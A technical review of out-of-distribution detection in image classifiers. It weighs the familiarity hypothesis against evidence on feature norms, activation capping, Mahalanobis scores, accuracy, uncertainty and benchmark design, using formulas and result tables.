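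Oh and colleagues then looked at novel images. Photographs of wild organisms that the network mistook for plant pots activated the core features of plant pots and hardly any of the core features of rosehips. Averaged over all classes, novel images activated the core features of their predicted class, but less strongly than true members did. This held for several sets of novel images. The pattern fits the familiarity hypothesis, and it appeared in a type of network that Dietterich and Guyer did not study. However, it comes partly from the method, since the core features are by definition the ones that training images of the class activate most. Oh and colleagues also did not measure how much each feature contributed to a logit, so their result bears on premise 2 more than on premise 3.

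Their detector helps with the question of whether all features weaken equally. They divide the activations of an image's core features by their total, which gives shares $P_i$, do the same for the class average, which gives $Q_i$, and compute

$$\text{EPD} = \sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

If a novel image had half the normal activation in every core feature, its shares would match the class's and the score would be zero. The detector can therefore work only if novel images lose some features more than others. It did work, with an average FPR95 of 41% over five outside datasets, against 64% for max softmax. In Oh and colleagues' plots, known images have a few very strong core features followed by a sharp drop, while novel images have a flatter profile. Uniform weakening therefore cannot be the whole explanation, at least in this network.

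Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found something that fits the hypothesis less neatly. They trained sparse autoencoders on several layers of an ImageNet network and had a model that processes both images and text describe what each sparse feature responds to. The same kind of model then judged whether the strongest concepts for an image fitted it. The concepts fitted more often for 200 known images than for 200 novel ones, and the gap was larger in later layers. So a novel image activates familiar concepts that are wrong for it, in addition to failing to activate others.

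This does not mean that the network detects anything new. The concepts come from training images, so there is no concept of a spout for a teapot to activate, and any concept it does activate is likely to fit badly. The autoencoder also partly forces the outcome. It keeps a fixed number of concepts active for every image, 128 or 384 depending on the transformer layer, even when the image activates all of them weakly. This design therefore cannot reproduce the finding that novel images activate 6 features instead of 10. Karmacharya and colleagues list the fixed number as a limitation, because some images may need fewer concepts than others.

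They also score an image by the angle between its sparse features and the average features for its predicted class, which ignores the features' overall strength. With the transformer, this gave an average AUROC of 0.924 on eight datasets of novel classes, against 0.753 for max logit. With an older convolutional network, the scores were closer, at 0.896 and 0.872. Knowing which familiar concepts are active therefore adds information beyond how strongly they are active, and adds much more in some networks than in others.

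### Familiar backgrounds and unexpected activations

A detector can also rely on familiar features in the background. *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2022) explained the decisions of existing detectors in terms of learned concepts. For images that a classifier labelled as dolphins, two concepts were especially important to the energy score: one resembled dolphin skin and the other the wavy surface of the sea. The detector accepted images whose pattern of concepts resembled that of ordinary dolphin photographs and rejected those whose pattern was very different. In the terms of the PASCAL VOC experiment, the sea is a neutral feature or an absence feature, because blurring the dolphin does not remove it. A detector can therefore miss a novel animal because it is in the sea, and flag a dolphin because it is in a tank. These explanations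 are not fully independent of the detector's decisions, because Choi and colleagues trained the concepts to separate accepted from rejected images.

In many networks, each feature in $z$ is also an average over all positions in the image, which can hide a strong local response. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior* (2024) reports that, just before this averaging, a few positions within a channel are much more likely to respond strongly to a known image than to a novel one. For example, a dog's ear produces a sharp peak at one position, while a novel object more often produces none. If this holds widely, the drop in $z$ that Dietterich and Guyer measured is a weaker version of a difference that is clearer before the averaging.

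The strongest challenge to their account of the logit comes from an earlier study of the same contributions. In *DICE*, Sun and Li (2021) plotted the average contribution of each feature to the airplane logit in a network trained on CIFAR-10. On photographs of airplanes, only some of the features contributed. On novel images, a considerable share of the features gave noisy contributions that varied widely from image to image. The variation was especially large among the features with the lowest average contributions, which normally count against the class.

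In Dietterich and Guyer's decomposition, features with negative weights barely matter, but in Sun and Li's plot they are a major source of unpredictability. These findings are compatible if the noise mostly averages out across images. A feature that raises one novel image's logit by 2 and lowers another's by 2 doesn't change the average shortfall, but it pushes the first image towards acceptance. Missing familiar features would then explain why novel images tend to score low, and unexpected activations would partly explain why some don't.

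Sun and Li tested their explanation by removing the weights with the smallest average contributions and computing the energy score from those that remained. On ImageNet, with outside datasets as the novel images, this cut FPR95 from 58% to 35%. On CIFAR-100, removing only a tenth of the weights clearly improved detection. But when Dietterich and Guyer tried the method on held-out classes, it helped little or not at all. Noisy activations may therefore matter more when the novel images come from a different source, with different textures and framing, than when they show new classes photographed in the same way.

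Rabinowitz and colleagues also attribute errors to unexpected activations, but in the features that a class's small weights suppress. They compared matching images to classes using the raw features $z$ with matching them using the contributions, which have already passed through the weights. Their measure combines correct classification with rejection of unknowns. With ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and iNaturalist plant photographs as the novel images, the raw features scored 0.746 and the contributions 0.426. With Hiera-H, a newer transformer, the scores were 0.854 and 0.853. Part of ResNet-50's gap may come from misclassifying known images rather than missing novel ones, because the measure counts both. Still, the network's feature vector held usable information that its separate contributions did not, and a decomposition of the logit leaves that information out by design.

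## Weak activations as a sign of novelty, and networks where the sign fails

Premise 2 says that objects from novel classes activate the learned features less than known objects do. The simplest overall measure of activation is the feature norm, the length of the vector $z$:

$$\|z\| = \sqrt{\sum_j z_j^2}$$

In the three-feature example, the dog has a norm of 3 and the teapot a norm of 0.71. If premise 2 holds for real networks, novel images should usually have smaller norms too.

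### Small norms in early experiments

Before 2022, several groups, including Vaze and colleagues, had measured smaller norms for novel images than for familiar ones. Dietterich and Guyer note that Tack and colleagues (2020) observed the same in a network trained without class labels to tell individual images apart, so the effect is not limited to classifiers.

Huang and colleagues trained a network to recognise celebrities and gave it ImageNet photographs, whose features gathered near a single point. They estimate this point from random noise and score an image by its distance from it. Images without faces were closest to the point, followed by things that look like faces, poor photographs of faces, and clear photographs of faces. The distance therefore reflects how well an image matches a clean training image, so a poor photograph of a real face scores as partly novel.

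Two-dimensional plots are weaker evidence than measured norms that novel images have small features. Tack and colleagues show novel images in the middle of a plot with the known classes around them, and Dietterich and Guyer have a similar plot for CIFAR-10. Both use methods that reduce hundreds of dimensions to two and try to keep neighbours together. These methods don't preserve lengths, so images in the middle of the plot need not have small features.

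Wang and colleagues added a layer that reduces the features to two numbers, and found that the resulting vectors had larger norms for known images than for novel ones, both on CIFAR-10 and on a collection of bird photographs. In one of the bird tests, the "novel" images differed by a covariate shift rather than in species, so a small norm can come from an unfamiliar setting as well as from an unfamiliar class.

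### Why training makes the norm larger

Ignoring the constant $b_k$, each logit is a product of two lengths and the cosine of an angle:

$$\ell_k = \|z\|\,\|w_k\|\cos\theta_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the features and the weights of class $k$. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, interpret the norm as the network's overall confidence and the direction of $z$ as the semantic content of the image.

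The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. Writing $a_k = \|w_k\|\cos\theta_k$ and keeping the direction of $z$ fixed, the effect of a longer vector on the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \|z\|} = \sum_k p_k a_k - a_y$$

This is negative whenever the correct class has the largest $a_k$, so a longer vector always reduces the loss on an image that the network classifies correctly. In the example, the dog's probability is 0.978 if its features are half their normal size, 0.9998 at normal size and 0.99999997 at twice that. The loss keeps falling as the vector grows and never reaches zero, though weight decay limits the growth. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Yu, Shin and colleagues, 2022) gives this reduction in loss as the reason why training forces the norms of both the features and the class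 weights to be large.

This pressure acts only on training images, but it can also lengthen the features of novel images that resemble them. Small feature norms for novel images are therefore plausible but not guaranteed.

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports that Park and colleagues (2023) showed the norm $\|z\|$ to be equivalent to a confidence score. A classifier hidden in the last layer could have one class for every possible direction of $z$, each with a weight vector of length 1. Its largest logit would belong to the class whose weights point along $z$, and would equal $\|z\|$. The norm is thus a kind of max logit that does not depend on the actual classes.

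For the same reason, the norm and the max logit can disagree. The dog in a car, with features (3, 3, 0), has a norm of 4.2, compared with 3 for an ordinary dog, but its max logit is only half the ordinary dog's. The teapot with a handle feature of 5 has a norm of 5.05, but its max logit is still 0.3. A network that responded strongly to something new in an image would therefore tend to give the image a large norm.

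### Novel images with strong activations

Sun, Guo and Li (2021) noticed that novel images often produce a few abnormally high activations. Their method, ReAct, caps every feature at a limit $c$ before computing the logits:

$$z_j \rightarrow \min(z_j,\, c)$$

Suppose a teapot's round lid sets off the wheel detector, giving the teapot features of (0.5, 4, 0.4). Its car logit is 8 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 7.1, which is higher than the dog's 6, so the max logit ranks the teapot as more familiar than the dog. If feature values are capped at 3, the dog's score stays at 6 and the teapot's falls to 5.1. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, ReAct cut the energy score's average FPR95 on four outside datasets from 58% to 31%.

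This contradicts premise 2 as a universal rule, but it weakens premise 3 less. The wheel detector is a familiar feature, and its strong response makes the teapot look like a car. Abnormal activations like this explain why the novelty detector misses some novel images, whereas the hypothesis is about why it catches the others.

ReAct's benefit also depends on the network. When Yu and colleagues applied it to VGG16, an older ImageNet network, the FPR95 of the energy score rose from 54% to 99%, and with a wide network trained on CIFAR-10 it rose from 29% to 86%. A limit helps only if the activations above it come mostly from novel images; otherwise it removes evidence that helps identify known images. Wang and colleagues found that ReAct did not help a well-trained CIFAR-10 classifier, where the energy score's average AUROC fell from 0.926 to 0.919. The best limit also differed between sets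 of novel images.

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues measured the norm after each block of layers in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Novel images of house numbers produced low norms in every block except the last, where they activated the network strongly. The researchers blame batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages and variances stored from the training images. An image with different statistics can come out of this step with large values, which a residual network adds to its running total. Moving the normalisation to the start of each block lowered the average FPR95 of a norm-based detector from 26% to 21%, which supports this explanation.

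That detector takes the norm from whichever block best separates training images from copies that have been cut into nine tiles and shuffled. With the wide CIFAR-10 network, its FPR95 was 14%, compared with 29% for the energy score. It did worse on photographs of places, which have a similar level of detail to CIFAR-10 images. Yu and colleagues explain that plain images activate few filters at any depth, while detailed images activate the early blocks strongly whatever they show. The norm therefore partly measures how much detail an image contains.

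Training choices also change the result. Wang and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 classifier with Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Its accuracy rose slightly, but the max logit's average AUROC on outside datasets fell from 0.944 to 0.866. They suggest that Mixup lowers the largest activations by splitting the confidence between two classes. The AUROC on held-out classes hardly changed, at 0.907 against 0.903.

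### Dietterich and Guyer's first prediction

Dietterich and Guyer predicted from the hypothesis that the max logit would detect novel classes better than the Mahalanobis score. Unlike the max logit, the Mahalanobis score weights the features the same way for every class. If detection depends on familiar features, the features that don't matter to a class should only add noise.

They compared four scores, including Sun and Li's DICE, on five divisions of classes into known and novel. The figures are AUROCs, and those in the first three columns are averages over five random divisions.

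| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNette | ImageNet, easy | ImageNet, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max logit | 0.883 | 0.757 | 0.814 | 0.818 | 0.732 |
| Max softmax | 0.878 | 0.726 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.718 |
| DICE | 0.868 | 0.738 | 0.771 | 0.815 | 0.733 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.597 | 0.540 | 0.454 | 0.635 | 0.515 |

ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and six of its classes are known here. Both ImageNet columns use all 1,000 ImageNet classes as known, and each uses a different set of 1,000 novel classes chosen by Vaze and colleagues.

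The prediction held in every column, by margins far larger than the variation between random divisions. A large gap remained even when Dietterich and Guyer added 80 classes to the training data for CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis score reached only 0.588, against 0.886 for the max logit.

The ImageNette result is odd, though. An AUROC of 0.454 is worse than chance, which means that novel images tended to be closer to a class mean than known images were. Irrelevant features would add noise and push the AUROC towards 0.5, but they wouldn't normally push it below, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the result.

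### Forty-four ImageNet networks

Müller and Hein tested 44 publicly available networks trained on ImageNet, including convolutional networks and transformers of many sizes. Their main set of novel images was NINCO, whose creators had removed pictures showing ImageNet classes. Natural novel images often had larger norms than ImageNet images in a range of these networks, including both networks trained only on ImageNet and networks pretrained on a larger collection. Only artificial images, such as noise, tended to have small norms.

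They say that Park and colleagues based their account mostly on simple networks trained for a very long time. Dietterich and Guyer also used fairly small convolutional networks. A pattern found in those networks may therefore not hold in large modern ones.

Larger norms for novel images do not necessarily mean that those images activate more of the familiar features. The norm squares each entry of $z$, so a large negative entry adds as much as a large positive one. Many transformers have negative features, and the absence of a pattern can appear as a strongly negative entry. The max logit still works in many of these networks, with an FPR95 of 32% on NINCO in one of the best. When a novel image has a large norm and a low max logit, the direction of its feature vector must agree poorly with every class. Premise 2 can therefore still hold for the features that count towards a class, but not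 for the overall strength of activation.

Müller and Hein also found that the norm largely determined the Mahalanobis score in most of the networks they examined closely. In SwinV2-B, a transformer that performed badly with this score, images with small norms scored as familiar, whether known or novel. These included many novel images, although novel images as a group did not have unusually small norms.

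Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature vector by its own length before estimating the class means and the covariance:

$$\hat z = \frac{z}{\|z\|}$$

They do the same to each test image, so the score depends only on the direction of its features. The table gives FPR95 in percent, so lower is better. The five datasets in the first row include NINCO and SSB-hard, a set of novel classes that closely resemble ImageNet classes.

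| Networks and novel images | Max logit | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 44 networks, five datasets | 49.0 | 42.5 | 34.9 |
| All 44 networks, NINCO | 55.2 | 53.8 | 42.9 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L, pretrained, NINCO | 31.5 | 34.6 | 18.4 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L, not pretrained, NINCO | 63.6 | 53.8 | 43.0 |
| SwinV2-B, pretrained, NINCO | 38.6 | 58.2 | 31.3 |
| SwinV2-B, pretrained, SSB-hard | 52.6 | 81.4 | 62.0 |

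ConvNeXtV2-L, a large convolutional network, had the best result on NINCO, 18.4%. Averaged over the five datasets, Mahalanobis++ beat the max logit in all 44 networks, and even the unmodified Mahalanobis score beat the max logit on average.

Normalisation made the Mahalanobis score worse in three of the 44 networks. Two of these are transformers trained with augreg, a carefully tuned mixture of data augmentation and regularisation. Their norms hardly vary, so there is little to correct. Another network started from the same pretrained weights as one of them and differed only in the final stage of training. It was slightly more accurate on ImageNet, but its FPR95 on NINCO with the Mahalanobis score was 69.8%, against 31.3% for the augreg network. Normalisation reduced it to 45.9%. Whether the norm distorts the score therefore depends on details of training that have little to do with how well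 the network classifies.

### Why shrinking the features makes them look familiar

To test the role of the norm directly, Müller and Hein multiplied the features of every novel image by a factor $\alpha$ and left those of the known images unchanged. In SwinV2-B, the Mahalanobis score detected every novel image when the features were doubled. It missed every novel image when the features were about half size, and also when they were all zero.

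This seems backwards, since an image with no active features should be as unfamiliar as possible. The squared distance from a scaled vector to a class mean explains it:

$$d(\alpha) = \alpha^2\, z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z \;-\; 2\alpha\, z^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k \;+\; \mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$$

At $\alpha = 0$ only the last term remains, which is the squared distance from the class mean to the origin. The detector accepts the zero vector if this squared distance is below the threshold for known images. That threshold is large because, by construction, the squared distance from a training image to its own class mean averages exactly the number of features, which is 1,024 for SwinV2-B.

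A hypothetical network has 100 independent features, each with a variance of 1 around its class mean. The class dog has a mean of 3 on four features and 0 on the other 96. A typical dog is at a squared distance of about 100 from the dog mean, because each feature contributes about 1. A threshold of about 124 accepts 95% of dogs. A blank image with all features at zero is at a squared distance of only 4 × 9 = 36, so it passes the threshold and is closer to the dog mean than a typical dog is.

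Suppose a novel image has features that vary as much as a dog's but has no raised values on the four dog features. Its squared distance from the dog mean is about 100 + 36 = 136, so the detector flags it. If all its features shrink by half, the 100 falls to 25 and the total to 61, so the detector accepts it. Shrinking the features moves the image into the region near the origin, which is within the allowed distance of every class mean, without making it any more like a dog.

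In a real network, differences in feature length make matters worse. Gaussian features in 1,024 dimensions should have nearly the same length within a class, but in SwinV2-B the lengths vary widely both within and between classes. The single covariance matrix is therefore too wide for some classes and too narrow for others. Normalising the features makes their spread more similar across classes, and an image can no longer seem familiar just because its features are weak.

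Earlier work found that the Mahalanobis score often failed on artificial images that should be easy to detect, such as a black or single-coloured picture. Müller and Hein attribute this to the small norms of such images. They count a test as failed if the detector accepts at least 10% of its images. With SwinV2-B, the detector failed 10 of 17 such tests before normalisation and none after.

Cook and colleagues found a related problem with large feature norms. When they estimated the probability density of a CIFAR-10 network's features, images with very large norms could get a low density. A perfect photograph of a cat might then count as novel because the network classifies it with such high confidence. Normalising the features, which leaves only their direction, solved this. With an ImageNet network, the density of the normalised features gave an AUROC of 0.982 on photographs of textures,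 against 0.868 for the energy score. But the energy score, which also depends on the norm, was better on photographs of plants and animals, at 0.906 against 0.818.

### Does a better distance score refute the hypothesis?

The case for refutation is that Dietterich and Guyer derived the prediction from the hypothesis and counted its success as evidence, so its failure on 44 larger networks should count against the hypothesis. Their reason for the prediction also looks weak. They blamed the Mahalanobis score's poor results on its use of every feature and one covariance matrix for all classes. Mahalanobis++ still uses both and differs only in discarding the length of the vector, and that was enough to beat the max logit. Some of the Mahalanobis score's weakness on their networks may therefore have come from small norms rather than irrelevant features, which would also explain the AUROC below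 0.5 on ImageNette.

It is uncertain how far this applies to Dietterich and Guyer's own networks. Müller and Hein also tested networks trained on CIFAR-100, including a ResNet-34, the type Dietterich and Guyer used for ImageNet. Its FPR95 was 75% with the max logit, 77% with the Mahalanobis score and 75% with Mahalanobis++. Normalisation hardly helped there, but the Mahalanobis score was also much closer to the max logit to begin with.

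In defence of the hypothesis, its original statement explains only why the max logit works. Predicting that the max logit should be the best score requires the extra assumption that features irrelevant to a class add only noise. If that assumption is false, the max logit can still work by detecting missing familiar features, while another score does better by using more of $z$.

A distance can also measure missing familiarity. After normalisation, the dog's features are (1, 0, 0) and the teapot's are (0.71, 0.42, 0.57). The teapot is far from the dog because fur makes up too little of its response, without any feature specific to teapots. Mahalanobis++ could therefore be a better detector of familiarity, one that compares the pattern of familiar features instead of adding them up. On the strong reading, the features hold no trace of novelty. Only a distance that came mainly from features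 unrelated to any known class, like the handle, would contradict this. Splitting the distance into the parts from familiar and unrelated features, as Dietterich and Guyer split the logit, would show which part is larger, but Müller and Hein compare only total scores.

The choice of novel images also matters. Dietterich and Guyer tested held-out classes, while most of the five datasets in the larger study come from other sources and differ from the training images in more than their classes. On SSB-hard, which isolates new classes, the max logit did better than Mahalanobis++ in SwinV2-B (see the table) but worse in a pretrained ConvNeXtV2-B, at 51.1% against 46.9%.

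Many of the 44 networks had also already learned to recognise these classes, because Vaze and colleagues drew them from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection on which those networks were pretrained. Their features may therefore respond to what is distinctive about the classes, and a distance score could use those responses even where the final ImageNet weights ignore them. This would be consistent with Dietterich and Guyer's remark that reliance on familiarity comes from training data without the novel classes, because here the training data included them. ConvNeXtV2-L without pretraining is the fairer test on NINCO. There Mahalanobis++ still accepted fewer novel images than the max logit (43.0% against 63.6%), though more than twice as many as it did with pretraining.

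On this evidence, the modest reading holds for scores computed from the logits. However, the max logit's advantage over distance scores no longer supports that reading, because the advantage depended on the network and on how the distance treated the norm.

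## Rival explanations: accuracy, uncertainty and a mismatched question

Researchers have explained the same successes and failures in three other ways. The first is that detection depends on the classifier's accuracy, and the second is that it depends on the classifier's uncertainty about which label to assign. The third is that the scores measure something that only sometimes coincides with novelty. All three overlap with the familiarity hypothesis, so the useful evidence comes from cases where the explanations predict different results.

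### Accurate classifiers detect novelty better

Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers that were more accurate on their known classes also tended to be better at detecting novel ones. The reverse might have been true, because a highly accurate classifier could have overfitted to its known classes. They trained a small convolutional network with ordinary training, using the max softmax score to detect novelty, and with two versions of ARPL, a method that learns a point in feature space for "everything unlike this class". They tested on held-out classes of digits, house numbers and small photographs, with five random divisions of the classes for each dataset. The correlation between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC on the novel ones was 0.95, where 1 would mean a perfect straight line.

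This figure pools easy and hard datasets. Digits are easy to classify and novel digits are easy to detect, while TinyImageNet photographs are hard in both respects. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect differences in difficulty between datasets. A second test on ImageNet avoids this problem because every network has the same known and novel classes. Across several families of networks, the correlation was 0.88 for novel classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within the ResNet family, it was 0.99 and 1.00.

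Vaze and colleagues made their classifier competitive with specialised methods by training it more carefully. Their changes included longer training, stronger data augmentation and label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less extreme probabilities. Together, these raised the AUROC of max softmax from 0.577 to 0.827 on TinyImageNet and from 0.677 to 0.901 on CIFAR-10. Similar changes raised the AUROC of OSRCI, an older specialised method, from 0.699 to 0.872 on CIFAR-10. Much of the apparent progress of specialised methods could therefore have come from better classifiers.

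They explain the link through calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, among the images to which it gives a top probability of $p$, it labels a share $p$ correctly:

$$P(\hat y = y \mid \hat p = p) = p$$

With unlimited data, the usual training loss is lowest for a perfectly calibrated classifier. Vaze and colleagues therefore expect more accurate classifiers to be better calibrated, and better calibrated ones to be less confident on novel images. The link between calibration and confidence on novel images is weak, because calibration concerns only images of known classes. A classifier of dogs and cars can be right about 99% of the known images it classifies with 0.99 confidence, and still classify every wolf with 0.99 confidence.

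### Where accuracy and detection come apart

Accuracy is a property of the network, so it can't explain why the same network detects novelty better with one score than with another, or detects some novel classes better than others. In the ImageNet test, a ResNet-50 with 78.8% accuracy had a max logit AUROC of 0.787 on the dissimilar novel classes and 0.728 on the similar ones. The familiarity hypothesis predicts this difference, since similar classes share more features with the training classes.

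Detection performance can also vary while accuracy stays the same. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, trained a small network on three classes of handwritten digits and used pictures of clothing as the novel images. Before training, they froze the class weights $w_k$ in various arrangements. Every version reached about 99.5% accuracy, but the AUROC was high only when the weights were evenly spread or free to change. High accuracy is therefore not enough for good detection, but the task was so easy that accuracy had almost no room to vary, so the experiment gives little evidence about harder tasks.

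Li and colleagues compared 54 networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. Their novel images came from ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet-21K images whose classes do not overlap with the 1,000 known ones. The AUROC of max softmax rose almost linearly with accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%, and varied much more above that. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and therefore on the supposedly novel classes, detected novel images far better than others with nearly the same accuracy. This suggests that detection depends on what the features represent, and that accuracy is a rough indicator of it.

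Some tasks are hard for classification but easy for novelty detection. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) describes one of its ImageNet tests this way. The known classes in that test are all dog breeds, and the novel ones are very different things. Under the familiarity hypothesis, the reason is that dog breeds share most of their features, which makes them hard to tell apart, while very different objects have few of those features.

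Accuracy may still improve detection if a more accurate network has learned more specific features of its known classes. Dietterich and Guyer predicted that extra training classes would improve both classification and detection for this reason. In their CIFAR-100 experiment, adding 80 training classes raised the max logit's AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, but the accuracy account predicts the same gain.

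### Novelty as uncertainty about the class

On the uncertainty account, the network is uncertain which label applies to a novel image, and its low top probability reflects this. Hendrycks and Gimpel used this top probability, the max softmax score, to find both images that the classifier mislabels and images from outside the training distribution. Using one score for both tasks makes sense if the classifier is uncertain in both cases.

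Pearce and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from overlap between classes, as with a handwritten digit halfway between 1 and 7. A picture of clothing should cause epistemic uncertainty in a digit classifier. A softmax layer can learn to express aleatoric uncertainty, but nothing in the layer itself lowers its confidence far from the training data. Yet softmax confidence reaches AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.99 in published tests of novelty detection, and methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05.

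Their explanation is close to the familiarity hypothesis, which appeared a year later. A deep network filters its input for the features that distinguish the known classes. A novel image usually lacks these features, or has them in unusual combinations. If the class weights are evenly spread and have length 1, the top probability is roughly

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1+(K-1)\,e^{-\|z\|\left(\frac{1}{K-1}+c\right)}}$$

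where $K$ is the number of classes and $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the features and the best-matching class weights. Pearce and colleagues interpret the norm $\|z\|$ as the strength of the features and $c$ as the familiarity of their combination. With ten classes, a strength of 8 and a familiarity of 0.9, the top probability is 0.997. Halving the strength lowers it to 0.86, and reducing the familiarity to 0.4 instead lowers it to 0.87.

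To test the filtering idea, they trained a network on digits shrunk to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels and then fed it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns that got the highest confidence were noisy but contained shapes that resembled digits.

For most novel images, then, missing familiarity leads to uncertainty, because weak features produce logits that are close together, which spreads the probability across the classes. The two accounts differ on images that strongly match two classes. The formula doesn't cover these images, because it assumes that an image matches all classes but one equally badly.

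*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) shows why such images matter by comparing scores on ambiguous images that belonged to the training distribution by construction. Scores based on softmax probabilities, including those that combine the predictions of several networks, separated these images well from ordinary ones. Three scores that compare an image's activations with those of the training images did not, although they detected images from outside the distribution well. The softmax therefore responds to both ambiguity and novelty, which are separate properties.

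Pearce and colleagues estimated how much this confusion lowers AUROC. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five datasets and used the other four as novel images. A score based on the spread of the softmax probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.884, which is 0.116 below a perfect score. They attributed 0.042 of that gap to ambiguous known images and to novel images that got high confidence, and the other 0.074 to overlap, where known and novel images have the same features. Better handling of uncertainty over the same features cannot fix overlap. But they counted as overlap whatever their statistical model of the features failed to separate, so a poor model would exaggerate it. The five datasets also contain few ambiguous images, so confusion with ambiguity may lower AUROC more on other datasets.

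### What ensembles can and can't add

Researchers who accept the uncertainty account often try to isolate the epistemic part. They train several networks, or use Bayesian methods that maintain a probability distribution over the network's weights $\theta$, and split the total uncertainty in two:

$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

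Here $H$ is entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, and $I$ measures how much the networks disagree. Suppose two networks classify dogs and cars. If both give an image probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the total uncertainty is 0.69 and all of it is aleatoric. If one network is certain of dog and the other of car, the average probabilities and the total uncertainty are the same, but all of the uncertainty is epistemic. If both are certain that a wolf is a dog, both parts are zero and the ensemble does not flag the wolf as novel.

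The third case shows why Dietterich and Guyer expect an ensemble to help much only if its networks learn different representations. One network might then rely on fur and another on muzzle shape, and they would disagree about animals with only one of these features.

Li and colleagues object to any use of epistemic uncertainty as a measure of novelty. As the number of known images grows, the data determine the weights more precisely, so epistemic uncertainty shrinks towards zero even though novel objects still exist. To illustrate this, they took fixed features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and trained a final layer to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks, with a probability distribution over that layer's weights. As they added training images, the distribution narrowed and novelty detection got worse, approaching the level of a single ordinary network.

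The argument holds only if the known images determine every weight that matters for novel ones. It could fail if the handle feature from the earlier example were zero on every training image. The feature's weights would then not affect any prediction in training, so more such images would not make the weights more certain, and a teapot that activated the feature would still get uncertain logits. But in Dietterich and Guyer's CIFAR-100 network, every feature was active on at least 20% of the known images, so the data constrained all the features' weights. Epistemic uncertainty over the final layer therefore fades with more data in the kind of network that the familiarity hypothesis describes.

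The experiment also varied only the final weights and left the features fixed. Dietterich and Guyer would therefore expect this result, but the experiment does not test ensembles of networks with different features.

### Detectors that measure something other than novelty

The objection to epistemic uncertainty is part of a broader argument by Li and colleagues that a classifier trained only on known classes cannot be expected to detect novel inputs, whatever score one computes from it. Scores based on the logits measure how uncertain the network is about which known label to assign, and distance scores measure how far an input's features are from those of the training images. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

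By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input $x$ is novel are

$$\frac{P(\text{novel}\mid x)}{P(\text{known}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid \text{novel})}{p(x\mid \text{known})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{novel})}{P(\text{known})}$$

and the known images provide information only about $p(x\mid \text{known})$. Li and colleagues give an example where known inputs are numbers with a mean of 0 and novel ones have a mean of 2, both normally distributed with a variance of 1. The numbers 2 and −2 are equally common among known inputs, so a detector based on their density treats them the same. But 2 is 7.4 times as common among novel inputs as among known ones, while −2 is about 400 times less common.

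This shows that no detector is best for every kind of novelty, but detectors can still be useful. Li and colleagues accept that these scores sometimes work reasonably well. Dietterich and Guyer also accept part of the argument, writing that detection by familiarity measures "a side effect" of novelty and not its true cause. The two groups disagree about whether the side effect measured by the logits is missing features or uncertainty about the label.

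The obvious remedy is to add an "other" class and train it on examples of novelty. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class. The network recognized bottles and cans as "other", since they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. On ImageNet, Bisgin and colleagues compared several methods that use such examples. Most worked well on the "other" classes used in training but tended to perform poorly on classes that were new at test time.

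Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the network to spread its probability evenly across the known classes when given images from outside them. Li and colleagues found that it improved detection on most of their semantic-shift tests with CIFAR-10. But it cut accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes with a covariate shift, since the network had learned to make uncertain predictions on unusual images in general.

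Some apparent failures of novelty detectors come from flaws in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose "novel" images included a class from the training data. A familiarity detector should accept images from that class. Removing the class raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

### How often the scores miss novel images

Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on three sets of novel images: ImageNet-OOD, photographs of textures, and photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist. The max softmax score averaged an FPR95 of 66.5%, and max logit, energy and entropy were all above 60%. Li and colleagues conclude that the networks label most novel images with too much certainty.

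A high FPR95 can also come from uncertainty about known images. The threshold has to accept 95% of them, so if some are ambiguous and score low, the threshold drops and more novel images pass. The average FPR95 therefore does not distinguish this uncertainty from overconfidence on novel images.

The two networks in the table show the pattern for max softmax and max logit. The figures are FPR95 in percent.

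| Novel images | ResNet-50, max softmax | ResNet-50, max logit | ConvNeXt V2-L, max softmax | ConvNeXt V2-L, max logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD | 77.4 | 80.4 | 69.6 | 71.0 |
| Textures | 66.2 | 54.4 | 55.1 | 46.8 |
| iNaturalist | 70.3 | 70.0 | 62.7 | 62.4 |

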